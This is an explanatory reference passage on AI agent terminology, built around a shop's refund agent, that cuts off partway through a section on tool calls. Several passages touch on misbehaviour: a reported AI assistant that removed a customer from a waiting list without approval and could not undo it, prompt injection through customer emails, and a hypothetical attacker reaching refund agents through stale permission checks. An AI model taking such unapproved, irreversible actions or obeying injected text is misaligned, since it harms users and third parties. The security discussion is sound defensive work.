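# AI agents and their security: what "agent", "tool call", "sandbox" and "agent control plane" mean

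## The parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model chooses actions and a program around the model carries them out, one after another, until the task ends. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Besides producing answers for a person to read, as a chatbot does, an agent can look up an order, edit a file, send an email or make a payment. Organisations already run agents that write software, process documents and deal with customers.

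When a program can act without a person approving each step, the people responsible for it want to know what it can reach, who allowed it to act there and what will stop it. People answer these questions using terms such as "agent", "tool call", "sandbox" and "agent control plane". Vendors, standards bodies and regulators define these terms differently, and much of the disagreement is about where one part of an agent ends and the next begins.

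For example, an online shop might run a support agent that reads customers' emails. The agent has four tools: `find_order` looks up an order, `check_policy` looks up the returns policy, `issue_refund` pays money back, and `send_email` writes to the customer. The shop lets the agent refund up to $100. A customer writes that the kettle in order 4471 arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund.

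### The model and its context

The model is the only part of the shop's agent that is AI. Weber (2026) writes in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* that "an LLM cannot act; it can only produce text." The surrounding software holds the database passwords and the payment account. A model also keeps nothing from one call to the next. According to Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a model on its own answers one prompt and stops.

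The context is everything the model receives for one call. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines it as a set of tokens, which are the words and word fragments that software splits text into before the model processes it. For the kettle email, the first context contains the shop's instructions, descriptions of the four tools and the email. Some systems label each piece with a role. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the role indicates how much weight a piece should have. The roles, from most weight to least, are system, developer, user and assistant. The model still receives all the pieces as one sequence of text. A hostile customer can write instructions into an email, hoping the model will follow them. Security engineers call this attack prompt injection.

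Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens for one call, input and output together. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Long contexts cause problems well before the window is full, because a model recalls information less accurately as the context grows, according to Anthropic. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the software replaces a long history with a shorter version. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model writes a summary that keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs and drops redundant tool results. OpenAI's server sends Codex a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted. Someone who later wants to know what was in the model's context at a given moment may therefore find only a summary, or an item they cannot read. In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, Liu (2026) recommends that organisations keep these summaries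 as records and open them to audit.

An agent's "memory" can be short-term or long-term. Short-term memory is the context of the current run. Long-term memory is storage outside the model, such as a file of notes or a database, from which the software copies text into a later context. The model may write the notes, but ordinary software saves and reloads them. The shop's agent has no long-term memory. If the customer writes again next week, the model will have no record of the kettle unless the software puts the old correspondence or the order's history into the new context.

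### The harness, the tools and the environment

The harness is the ordinary program around the model. It assembles the context, calls the model, reads the output, runs any tool the model requested, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Liu, a computer scientist at the United Nations University, traces the word to the gear used to direct an animal's power. He divides harness design into eight layers, from the choice of model at the bottom, through context, tools and permissions, to the interface where a person can start, interrupt or resume the agent. The permission layer matters most for security. Liu describes its role with a question: "Under what conditions may a proposed model action become an external action?"

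A tool is a function outside the model that the model can ask the harness to run. Two of the shop's tools only read information. The other two, `issue_refund` and `send_email`, have side effects, meaning they change something in the world. In the systems Liu compared, harnesses commonly run several reads at once but control writes more tightly, because simultaneous writes can make the resulting state impossible to reproduce and the audit trail impossible to follow.

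The environment is what the tools read and change: the shop's order database, its policy pages, the payment provider and the mail system. This is close to Liu's usage, in which the environment is the task world and the harness lets the agent act in it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) uses "environment" more broadly, to include the product the agent runs in and the files, websites and systems it can access. In that sense, moving the same agent from a personal phone to a corporate laptop changes its environment, and with it the harm a mistake could do.

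These parts work together in the agent loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the loop as planning, acting, observing the outcome and repeating. The model does the planning, and the harness turns the model's output into actions and the outcomes back into input. The study also cautions that a verb like "plans" means only that the agent produces output that others would associate with planning if it came from a person.

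The model in an agent is AI, and the rest is ordinary software, with some exceptions. A tool can be another agent, with its own model and harness. Some systems add a guardrail agent, a second model that checks the first one's inputs and outputs against rules. Compaction often uses a model too. A buyer told that "the software checks every refund" should ask whether code or another model does the checking, because code will give the same verdict on the same refund every time and a model may not.

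*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* includes a diagram of an agent's five components: the LLM, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the guidance with five other security agencies, from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and published it in May 2026. In the shop's agent, the four functions are the tools, and the order records and returns policy are the data sources. The harness is harder to place. "Planning workflows" might cover its loop, but no component clearly covers holding the payment credentials and running the refund. The guidance refers to these functions indirectly, by listing "action and execution privileges" among an agent's attributes. A product checklist based on the diagram should also include the harness.

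### One refund, step by step

The harness moves first. It detects the new email, puts together the first context and sends it to the model. The rest of the run goes like this:

| Model call | What the model outputs | What the harness does next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request for `find_order` with order number 4471 | Queries the order database and adds the result to the context: one kettle, $64, delivered nine days ago |
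| 2 | A request for `check_policy` on goods that arrive damaged | Fetches the rule and adds it: full refund within 30 days |
| 3 | A request for `issue_refund` on order 4471, amount $64 | Applies whatever checks the shop has coded, instructs the payment provider and adds the reply: refund accepted |
| 4 | A request for `send_email`, including the text of the message | Sends the message through the shop's mail system and adds the reply: sent |
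| 5 | A closing sentence, with no tool request | Finds no request to carry out and ends the loop |

The model stops after each tool request, and the harness has to call it again with the result, so four tool calls take five model calls. Each model call includes the earlier context, so the model receives the customer's email five times. Bolin describes the same process in Codex, whose software appends each result to the prompt and queries the model again until the output contains no more tool calls. Input soon outweighs output, and Liu cites a report from Manus, a company that makes a general-purpose agent, of about 100 input tokens for every output token in its loops.

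The model's outputs determined the order of the steps in the table. If `check_policy` had returned a rule against refunds on sale items, the model's next output would probably have been a request to send a polite refusal instead of a refund. In a workflow, by contrast, a programmer fixes the order in advance and the model fills in particular steps.

In the third call, the model produces text containing a number, and the customer gets her money because the harness acts on that text. If the model had written $640 instead of $64, a harness with the $100 limit coded into it would reject the refund. If the limit exists only as a sentence in the shop's instructions, it is just part of the model's context. The model will probably follow it, but nothing outside the model checks the amount. The description "the agent may refund up to $100" fits both arrangements, so a buyer can't tell from a contract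 with only that wording which one it has bought.

The timing of the harness's permission checks also matters. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical customer-support agent whose permissions the system checks only at start-up. An attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component, and the agent, relying on those old approvals, calls account-management functions that should have needed a fresh check for each request. The attacker then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

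The fifth output might read "I have refunded the customer $64", but the model could have produced that sentence without any refund taking place. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, which records what the agent output and which tools it called, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may report a booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide's sample test for a refund agent checks the transcript for a refund call of no more than $100 and the records for a refund that went through.

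### Why the vocabulary is mixed

The terms come from different fields. "Agent" comes from AI research. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, an agent is a function that takes in an observation and returns an action. "Sandbox" comes from computer security, where engineers run untrusted programs behind a barrier, and "control plane" comes from networking. Vendors then added their own terms. Weber observes that several of the terms seem to have started in the laboratories of leading vendors and reached academic papers afterwards. This reverses the usual order and may help explain why the field has so few settled definitions.

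The meaning of "harness" varies between sources. Bolin calls the Codex harness "our agent", so when he writes that the agent executes a tool call, he means the ordinary program. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), uses the term "scaffolding software". In January 2026 Anthropic used "harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms. For Reid and colleagues, the harness runs the loop, and the scaffold is additional software that supplies tools and memory. Hugging Face places instructions and tool descriptions in the scaffold and execution in the harness, but concedes that many of these terms have no universally accepted definition. Anthropic's own definitions also vary. On 2 April 2026 its *Agent Harness Design* (2026) counted the loop, the tools, context management and guardrails as parts of the harness. One week later Anthropic defined the harness as the instructions and guardrails under which the model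 operates, such as an instruction to flag any expense over $100, and listed tools separately.

None of these usages is wrong, and engineers on one team can usually sort them out in conversation, but people who rely on a written description of someone else's system cannot do so as easily. A buyer who knows which model a product uses still does not know how the product will behave. In one early demonstration that Liu cites, putting the older model GPT-3.5 in an agent loop raised its score on a coding test from 48.1% to 95.1%. Auditors need to know which component checks permissions and which records survive compaction, and Liu points out that systems differ most on details like these, which are not visible from outside. A regulator has to decide whether a duty applies to the model, the harness or the whole product, because different companies may supply each. Incident investigators need to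 know which part failed. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes further ahead than the gym permitted. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and could not undo the removal. An investigator would have to establish whether the model had explicitly requested the removal, whether the harness had any check that should have stopped it, and why the booking system accepted it. If the incident report says only that "the agent" did it, the gym, the assistant's maker and the user can each read that as someone else's fault.

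## How to tell whether a system is an agent

Suppose the online shop adopts a policy that every AI agent must have a named owner and a yearly security review. The support agent that refunded the kettle clearly falls under it. The shop also runs a chatbot that answers questions about delivery times, an older program that uses a model to help sort emails, and a thermostat in the warehouse. Each of these is an agent under at least one published definition, so whoever applies the policy has to know which definition its drafters meant.

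### Perceiving, acting and pursuing goals

The broadest definition in common use comes from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig first published in 1995. According to the Wikipedia article *Intelligent agent*, the book defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A robot with cameras and wheels qualifies, and so does a program that reads data and makes recommendations. *Validity Is What You Need* (Benthall and Clark, 2025) points out that the textbook also gives a stricter account, in which an agent, unlike a mere program, operates under autonomous control, perceives its environment, persists for a long time, adapts to change and takes on goals. Defining agents "in the sense of Russell and Norvig" could therefore cover almost any device with a sensor and an actuator,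 or a much smaller group of systems.

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, tried to bring order to a word that researchers were already using in conflicting ways. They separated a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. An agent in the weak sense has four properties:

- Autonomy: it operates without people directly intervening, and has some control over its actions and internal state.
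- Social ability: it communicates with other agents and possibly with people.
- Reactivity: it perceives changes in its environment and responds in time.
- Pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuing goals.

In the stronger sense, an agent has these properties and its designers also describe or build it using concepts that normally apply to people, such as belief, intention and obligation. But people can describe almost anything that way. Wooldridge and Jennings quote the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who observed that one can coherently treat a light switch as a co-operative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to. That description isn't useful, because the mechanical explanation is simpler. Wooldridge and Jennings concluded that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description involves attitudes like belief and desire. This definition may suit research,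 but whether a system meets it depends on how much the observer knows. A supplier's engineer may be able to explain mechanically how a product works, while its buyer can only describe it as "wanting" to close tickets, so they would classify the same product differently.

The international standard ISO/IEC 22989:2022, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, defines an AI agent as something automated that "senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals". The definition mentions no mental states other than goals. The standard defines "automated" separately as functioning without human intervention under specified conditions.

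Under ISO/IEC's much stricter definition, an autonomous system can change "its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. The support agent can choose how to handle the kettle complaint, but it cannot switch from refunds to share trading, and the shop can turn it off. It is automated and, in the standard's terms, heteronomous, meaning that it operates under outside control. If a contract adopts the ISO/IEC definitions but uses "autonomous agent" in the ordinary marketing sense, it promises the buyer a system that can change its own goal or domain of use without oversight.

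### Who controls the steps

The support agent and an older program that calls a model and pays refunds both perceive and act. Developers who build on LLMs usually distinguish them by asking what controls the order of the steps. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) defines workflows as systems in which LLMs and tools are "orchestrated through predefined code paths", and agents as systems in which LLMs "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage" and keep control of how they do the task. It later describes agents more plainly as LLMs that use tools in a loop and respond to feedback from the environment.

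The shop could handle the kettle with a workflow. Its code would look up the order, fetch the returns policy, ask the model whether the email describes damaged goods, and pay the customer the same $64 if the answer is yes. But if a customer forgets to give an order number, the workflow can only follow a branch that a programmer wrote for that situation, or stop. An agent's model can request an email asking for the number, or try the order search with the customer's name, even if nobody planned for either. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where predictability matters, and agents for open-ended tasks, where the number of steps can't be known beforehand. Agents cost more to run, and their errors can compound.

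The line between workflows and agents is less clear than the two definitions suggest. In routing, one of Anthropic's workflow patterns, a model classifies an input to choose which of several paths it follows. LangChain, which makes widely used software for building agents, defines an agent as a system that "uses an LLM to decide the control flow of an application" (quoted in Bent, 2025, *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*). A router does this once per email, so the same program can be a workflow under Anthropic's definition and an agent under LangChain's.

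Another pattern, orchestrator-workers, is harder to classify. A central model breaks a task into subtasks while the system is running and hands them to other models. Anthropic lists this as a workflow but notes that the central model, not a programmer, determines the subtasks. Weber reports that some authors count it among autonomous systems because a model determines how many model calls a task takes. Presumably Anthropic calls it a workflow because code still fixes the overall sequence of splitting the task, delegating the subtasks and combining the results. A buyer who hears that a product is "only a workflow" should ask what the code fixes, because it may fix which tools run, in which order and how often, or it may fix very little.

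OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, from April 2025, first defines agents loosely as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", then adds two requirements. The LLM must manage how the task is carried out, including recognising when it is complete. It must also have tools for gathering information and taking action, and choose among them as the task proceeds. OpenAI excludes applications that contain an LLM but do not use it to control execution, such as simple chatbots and sentiment classifiers.

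OpenAI's position is close to Anthropic's in substance, but the two companies use "workflow" differently. For OpenAI, a workflow is any sequence of steps that meets a user's goal, such as booking a restaurant table, and an agent performs workflows. For Anthropic, a workflow follows fixed steps and is the alternative to an agent. If a supplier offers "AI workflow automation", a buyer who has read Anthropic's post will expect fixed steps, while one who has read OpenAI's guide may expect an agent.

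The phrase "on your behalf" also brings in the legal and economic meaning of "agent", a person who acts for someone else, the principal. Benthall and Clark keep this meaning apart from the research one. Russell and Norvig, Wooldridge and Jennings, and ISO/IEC all define agents without a principal. The phrase therefore raises the question of whose purposes the system serves, which the research definitions leave open.

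OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* says an agent can plan, decide and act independently towards a goal, within guardrails that people set. OpenAI's developer documentation describes agents as planning and completing tasks with tools, working with other agents and maintaining context from step to step. A coding assistant that asks its user to approve every command fits the documentation's description well enough, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it acts "independently".

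The software developer Simon Willison (2025) settled on defining agents as "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". An engineer can check much of this in the code by finding the loop, the tools it runs and the condition that ends it. In *Building effective agents*, an earlier note on Anthropic's post of the same name, Willison complained that most people who say "agent" assume everyone else shares their definition.

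*Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper about the law's difficulties with agentic AI, merges the technical documentation of Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and C3.ai into one definition. Under this definition, a system pursues defined goals by perceiving its context, planning and carrying out several steps, with access to tools, external systems and other agents. It needs little human intervention "once objectives are set", and adapts to human feedback. This is a fair guide to what large developers' definitions have in common, but none of the six companies wrote it. For a contract that needs Google's or Microsoft's own definition, the company's documentation for the relevant product is a better source.

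### Two official definitions and a minimal one

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that does economic and policy research, published a working paper on these terms on 13 February 2026. According to an article about the paper on the OECD's AI site, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, AI agents are systems that "perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy", use tools as needed to achieve specific goals, and adapt to changing inputs and contexts. Under this definition, the degree of autonomy may be small, and a system that needs no tools can apparently still qualify.

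The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) surveys existing definitions. Its lead authors, Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto, identified the features cited most often, examined how each source describes them, and matched them to the elements of the OECD's definition of an AI system. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports the results. All 18 sources reviewed mention objectives and outputs, and the outputs are typically actions. Autonomy is also common. Influence on the environment and adaptiveness appear often but not in all of them, and many definitions only imply inference, the step from input to output. Just four of the 18 mention data or input.

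Objectives and outputs, the features all 18 sources include, are the least useful for classifying a system, because they are part of the OECD's definition of every AI system. Even a spam filter has both. An agent must differ in the kind of output it produces, an action rather than a prediction or a text, and in how autonomously it acts. The categories also have no separate entry for tool use or for control of the steps, so the counts do not show how many of the sources would agree with Anthropic on workflows.

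In guidance published in May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies treat the AI model as the deciding feature of an agent. They say agents "fundamentally rely on an AI model", such as an LLM, to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and take actions, whereas generative AI produces text, images or other content for people to use. They add that agentic systems differ from traditional LLM systems by accomplishing underspecified objectives, acting autonomously, behaving in a goal-directed way and making long-term plans. These traits work better as a description of typical systems than as a checklist. The support agent dealt with the kettle in four tool calls and made no long-term plan, yet it is plainly the sort of system the guidance covers.

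Weber's definition requires the least of an LLM-based system, counting any "prompt-and-response system component, with or without access to tools" as an agent. An agent's identity depends mainly on its prompt, so one model with two different sets of instructions can be two agents. Weber chose a broad definition to cover all the building blocks of LLM-based software, from simple chats to teams of agents. Several chat platforms also use the word this way. They let users save a prompt for a recurring task and call the result a custom agent, even though most of these agents have no connection to outside applications.

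*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent as any compound software system that contains at least one AI model and takes actions within an environment. Unlike Weber's definition, this one requires the system to act, but it is still broad because the model does not have to choose the actions.

### Five systems compared

The table applies these definitions to the thermostat, the chatbot, the email program, the support agent and a team of agents. The thermostat switches the heating on below 16°C. The chatbot answers questions using only its instructions. In the email program, a model labels each message "damaged goods" or "other", and fixed code does the rest, including paying refunds of up to $100. In the team, a co-ordinating agent passes cases to a refund agent, a fraud agent and a delivery agent. Where a source does not directly discuss a kind of system, the verdict is inferred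 from the source's wording.

| Definition | Thermostat | Chatbot without tools | Fixed workflow with one model step | Support agent | Team of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig (perceives and acts) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wooldridge and Jennings (weak notion) | No | No | No | Probably | Probably |
| ISO/IEC | Yes, read literally | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | No | No | No | Yes | Depends on who directs the steps |
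| OpenAI | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| OECD | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | No | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Weber | No | Yes | The model step only | Yes | Each member |

Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends largely on whether the definition requires AI. A thermostat senses the temperature and acts to reach a set value, which is enough to meet Russell and Norvig's short definition. It also meets ISO/IEC's added requirements of automation and a goal, if a set temperature counts as "its" goal. The standard defines "AI system" separately but does not use the term in its definition of an AI agent, so a drafter who borrows the definition should add it. Anthropic, OpenAI, the six agencies and Weber all require a model. Wooldridge and Jennings exclude the thermostat for other reasons, because it takes no initiative and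 communicates with nobody. According to PPC Land, the OECD paper uses a thermostat to illustrate the difference between autonomy and agency, although the paper's wording might seem to include it as an agent. A thermostat operates without people but cannot reason about goals.

Whether the chatbot is an agent depends on whether producing text counts as acting. A program that makes recommendations meets Russell and Norvig's definition, so one that answers questions should too. Under the ISO/IEC definition, the reply is certainly a response to the environment but may not be an action. The OECD's definition of an AI system raises the same difficulty, since it counts content among the outputs that can influence an environment. Weber's definition requires only a prompt and a response, so the chatbot meets it. OpenAI explicitly excludes simple chatbots, and the six agencies would class this one as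 generative AI. It doesn't meet Anthropic's definition because it has no tool usage to direct. It also fails Wooldridge and Jennings's weak notion of an agent because it waits for questions instead of taking initiative.

Benthall and Clark point out that developers already train chatbots by reinforcement learning, with users' approval of the answers as the reward, so the chatbots are agents in the sense used in reinforcement learning. They take this as a sign that the research criteria are less precise than they look.

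The disagreement about the email program matters most in practice because the program pays out money. Russell and Norvig and ISO/IEC look at what a system does, and this one reads emails and issues refunds without a person. Anthropic and OpenAI look at what the model controls, which here is a single label. Wooldridge and Jennings would find no initiative in the program. The OECD's "degree of autonomy" might cover a program that runs unattended, but this one adapts to new circumstances only through branches that programmers wrote. The model interprets the email and code takes the action, and the six agencies' wording does not make clear whether that is enough reliance on the model. Weber calls the model step an agent and the whole program a workflow.

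The right definition depends on the purpose of the shop's policy. If the policy is meant to cover systems whose behaviour nobody can list in advance, Anthropic's distinction works well and the policy can leave out the email program. If the shop mainly worries about money going to the wrong people, leaving out the email program is a mistake, because its model could mislabel an email just as the support agent's model could misread one, and both systems can pay out $100.

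Verdicts on the team vary because it can be counted as one agent or several. Weber counts each member. OpenAI's guide describes a manager pattern in which one agent calls the others as tools, so a customer would deal with what looks like a single agent. Under Anthropic's definitions, the team is an agent if the co-ordinator's model decides which colleague to call and when to stop. If code splits the task once and then combines the answers, the team fits Anthropic's orchestrator-workers pattern and is a workflow. An inventory of the shop's agents could therefore list the team as one entry, four entries or none.

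Only the support agent comes close to being generally accepted as an agent. Wooldridge and Jennings might hesitate to call it one because it does nothing until an email arrives, but within a case it looks up the policy without anyone telling it to. It also meets the definition this reference uses, a model and harness that choose and take actions in a loop. For a less familiar product, an engineer can test whether the model chooses the next step by changing one tool's reply to something the programmers did not anticipate, such as a returns policy that requires a photograph of the damage. An agent will probably send a message asking for the photograph, while a workflow will carry on as before, follow some existing branch or fail. Reading the code that selects the next step is more reliable, if the supplier allows it.

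### What "agentic AI" refers to

Some organisations use "agentic AI" for any system that contains an AI agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners define agentic AI systems as containing "one or more agents", so the shop's support agent is one. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* generally reserves the term for "systems composed of multiple co-ordinated AI agents". These systems break down tasks, collaborate and pursue complex objectives for long periods, in less predictable environments and with minimal human supervision. Under this definition, the support agent is an AI agent but not agentic AI. If the shop's insurance policy excludes losses from "agentic AI", whether it covers a wrong refund by the support agent depends on which definition applies.

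Anthropic's category of "agentic systems" is broader than either because it includes workflows, so the email program is agentic without being an agent. The merged definition of an agentic AI system in *Mind the Gap* mentions access to "other agents", so a strict reader could conclude that it excludes an agent working alone.

Inria (2026), the Chilean centre of a French computer science institute, reviewed several definitions of agentic AI and found two characteristics in all of them: a level of autonomy in achieving a goal, and orchestrated collaboration among several agents connected to their environment. Inria cites the OECD paper, so its apparent support for the OECD is not independent. Weber finds that some authors use "agentic AI" as an umbrella term that includes single agents, while others use it as a synonym for multi-agent systems.

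A definition based on the number of agents is hard to apply when that number changes. The six agencies note that some systems can create sub-agents for particular subtasks. A coding agent might start a job alone and become agentic AI, in the OECD's sense, ten minutes later. In Weber's survey, the coding agents of four major providers all had the same design, a loop in which one agent reasons, acts and delegates to subagents. Similarly, if the shop adds a second model to inspect each refund as a safety check, it has two agents by Weber's definition, though Weber does not treat such supervisors as part of a system's architecture.

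Benthall and Clark doubt that the number of agents means much. They argue that splitting a problem among several dedicated "agents" is often just software architecture, like breaking a long program into subroutines. It can improve performance or make maintenance easier, but it doesn't by itself change who is responsible or the system's goal. This argument is persuasive when one company has divided one long prompt into three short ones, but weaker when the agents hold different permissions or when one treats another's output as reliable. The agencies' guidance describes a hypothetical system in which partial failures cause some agents to produce false outputs, which other agents accept as true, spreading the errors through the system. Someone assessing that risk needs to know that there are several agents and how they are connected, and can't learn this from the label "agentic AI" under either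 definition.

Benthall and Clark propose defining agentic AI by its commercial use. Their "realist" definition treats it as a way of delivering software, comparable to software as a service, in which an AI product takes several connected steps inside a business's processes. Under this definition, a deep-sea robot that finds its own way and collects unknown species would not be agentic AI, however independent it was. The definition describes what many buyers are being offered, but it is a poor basis for a security rule because the risks of independent action do not depend on the business model.

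The chipmaker NVIDIA describes agentic AI as a system that perceives, reasons, acts, and improves itself by learning from feedback. The shop's support agent does not learn from its cases, so on a strict reading it would not meet this definition.

### Replacing one word with criteria and grades

Bent, a researcher at Duke University, thinks the word "agent" is unclear on its own, however carefully people use it. Even in 1999, according to a textbook on multi-agent systems, the term had no universally accepted definition, and the one point of general agreement seemed to be that autonomy was important. LLMs have added to the confusion. Bent compares two papers from the same AI conference that both have "agents" in their titles. One is about connecting several language models to make medical decisions, and the other is about training agents by reinforcement learning to play hide and seek and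 find treasure. These systems have almost nothing in common, which makes it hard to compare research on "agents".

Bent proposes keeping the word "agent" but requiring a system to meet three minimum criteria. It must act on its environment in ways that change it measurably, meaningfully and persistently. It must pursue goals by planning and acting over several steps, adapting to circumstances. It must also keep and update some representation of its environment's state that persists between interactions. Simple chatbots, basic classifiers and static expert systems (older programs that apply fixed rules to a specialist's problem) do not qualify. A model with tools may qualify, depending on how its developers built it, and so may a recommendation system.

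Systems that pass then receive grades on five dimensions of what Bent calls agenticness, the degree to which a system has the characteristics people associate with agents. Each dimension runs from threshold through intermediate to advanced. These are Bent's illustrative grades for a household vacuum robot and for an LLM-based personal assistant that manages a calendar, plans travel and makes calls:

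| Dimension | What it grades | Vacuum robot | Personal assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | How well the system perceives and changes its surroundings | Threshold | Intermediate |
| Goal-directed behaviour | How complex its goals and plans are | Threshold | Intermediate |
| Temporal coherence | How well it keeps track of things over time | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| Learning and adaptation | How far it improves with experience | Its weakest dimension | Threshold |
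| Autonomy | How well it operates and handles errors without guidance | Intermediate | Intermediate |

A buyer learns more from a graded description, such as "an agent with intermediate autonomy that barely learns", than from the label "agent" alone. Grading also lets people disagree about one property without arguing over whether the product is an agent at all. There are several competing scales for grading autonomy.

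The minimum criteria are less convincing, because they don't give clear answers in ordinary cases. The support agent, for example, keeps its context only until a case closes, so its state persists and it qualifies if an "interaction" is one tool call, but not if it is one customer's case. Bent also excludes static expert systems partly because they cannot learn, although learning is a graded dimension, not a minimum requirement. The vacuum robot cannot improve with experience either, but Bent grades it anyway. Two assessors working from the paper could easily reach different results.

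Bent acknowledges that the framework is qualitative and needs measurable standards. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) addresses part of this need by dividing the same five dimensions into components and collecting the published metrics and benchmarks for each in a public resource called the Agent Compendium. For example, it lists tool use, navigation, spatial analysis, consistency and robustness under environmental interaction.

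One of the measures, the Tool Dexterity Index, gives an agent +1 for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool. The index is the sum of these scores divided by the number of opportunities to use a tool. If the support agent has four opportunities, makes the best use of a tool in three, and in the fourth emails staff about the returns policy when it could have called `check_policy`, its index is (3 − 0.5) ÷ 4, or 0.625.

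Measures like this are precise, but they cannot be combined into an overall grade. The navigation score in the same dimension measures whether a robot reaches its destination, with a deduction for taking a longer route than necessary. A robot's route-finding and a support agent's choice of tools both count as environmental interaction, but their scores cannot be meaningfully compared. Most of the measures also test skill. An agent that scores 0.2 on tool use can have the same access to the payment system as one that scores 0.9, and the less skilled agent may be more dangerous. Lassiter and Bent give evaluators a much better way to describe how capable an agent is, but a security reviewer still has to find out separately what the agent can access.

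There is also a case for leaving the word broad. Bent cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who sees a grey zone between prompting a model once, which is clearly not an agent, and a system that plans, uses tools and works through many steps, which clearly is. A strict line through that zone could discourage useful research on systems that the definition excludes. Bent replies that the current breadth already does more harm than good to scientific discussion, and that the graded dimensions preserve flexibility. In 1995, Wooldridge and Jennings thought it hardly mattered if people building useful applications disagreed about terminology, though they also warned that "agent" might become a "noise" term.

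Weber gives better evidence for the broad side, using a minimal definition to describe 22 very different systems in the same terms. The product labels reflected differences in how the systems worked. "Copilot" generally referred to a system that routes a request to specialised components inside a host application while the user confirms each step. As vendors moved to the label "agent", the systems began to plan and carry out several steps and show the user only the outcome. Weber chose the systems as illustrations, so they may not represent the market, and vendor usage may have settled since Bent wrote in 2025. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that the word is no longer useful, at least as a product label.

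The strongest security argument for a broad definition is that a narrow one can exclude risky systems. A supplier could build a refund system that keeps no state between interactions and argue that it fails Bent's third criterion and so is not an agent, even though it could still send money to a fraudster. If the shop's policy covered every system that contains a model and can cause side effects, it would cover the refund system too. The email program and the support agent would also need an owner and a review, but the chatbot and the thermostat would not. The shop could then use Bent's dimensions to decide how thorough each review should be.

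## How to read a tool call

A tool call is a model's structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. Ordinary software, not the model, carries out the request, as the kettle refund showed. Anyone reading a log, a bill or an incident report therefore has to distinguish what the model requested from what the software did.

### One refund, from definition to log entry

Before any customer writes in, a developer has to define the tool. In the format that OpenAI's *Function calling* describes, the shop's definition might look like this:

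```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund one order. Use only after check_policy allows it.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string", "description": "For example 4471"},
      "amount_usd": {"type": "number", "description": "Amount in US dollars"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount_usd"],
    "additionalProperties": false
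  },
  "strict": true
}
```

The part under `parameters` is the tool's schema, a machine-readable list of the arguments the tool accepts and their types. This one requires an order number and an amount, and allows no other arguments. The model receives the definition but never the code behind it, so a reviewer who wants to check the $100 limit has to ask for the code as well. OpenAI bills the definition as input. The model also reads the tool's description, so whoever writes it can influence the model, honestly or dishonestly.

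In the third model call of the kettle case, the model outputs a request:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_refund_1",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": "{\"order_id\":\"4471\",\"amount_usd\":64}"
}
```

No money has moved yet. The harness first validates the request by checking that the tool exists, that both arguments are there and that the amount is a number. The `strict` setting in the tool's definition makes the model's output reliably fit the schema. Without it, the output may not fit, and the setting is off by default in one of OpenAI's two main interfaces.

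A request can fit the schema and still be wrong. If the refund should be 64, an amount of 640 is still a valid number, and another customer's order number is still a valid string. The shop's code has to catch these mistakes by comparing the request with the order, or the developer can give the model fewer chances to make them. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that the software already has, and one of its examples is a refund function with no order number argument, because code supplies the number. The shop's code could also take the amount from the order. The model could then no longer misplace a decimal point, but it could still refund someone who wasn't entitled to a refund.

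The harness then runs the permission check, applying the shop's rules on what this agent may do. If it rejects a $640 request because of the $100 limit on each call, the model might well request $100 next, and then another $100, so the shop also needs a limit on each order.

If the request passes, the harness instructs the payment provider. It then returns the result to the model, with the same ID so that the model can match it to the request:

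```json
{
  "type": "function_call_output",
  "call_id": "call_refund_1",
  "output": "{\"status\":\"accepted\",\"refund_id\":\"rf_208\"}"
}
```

Here "accepted" means that the provider has taken the instruction. The money may reach the customer days later, or the bank may return it.

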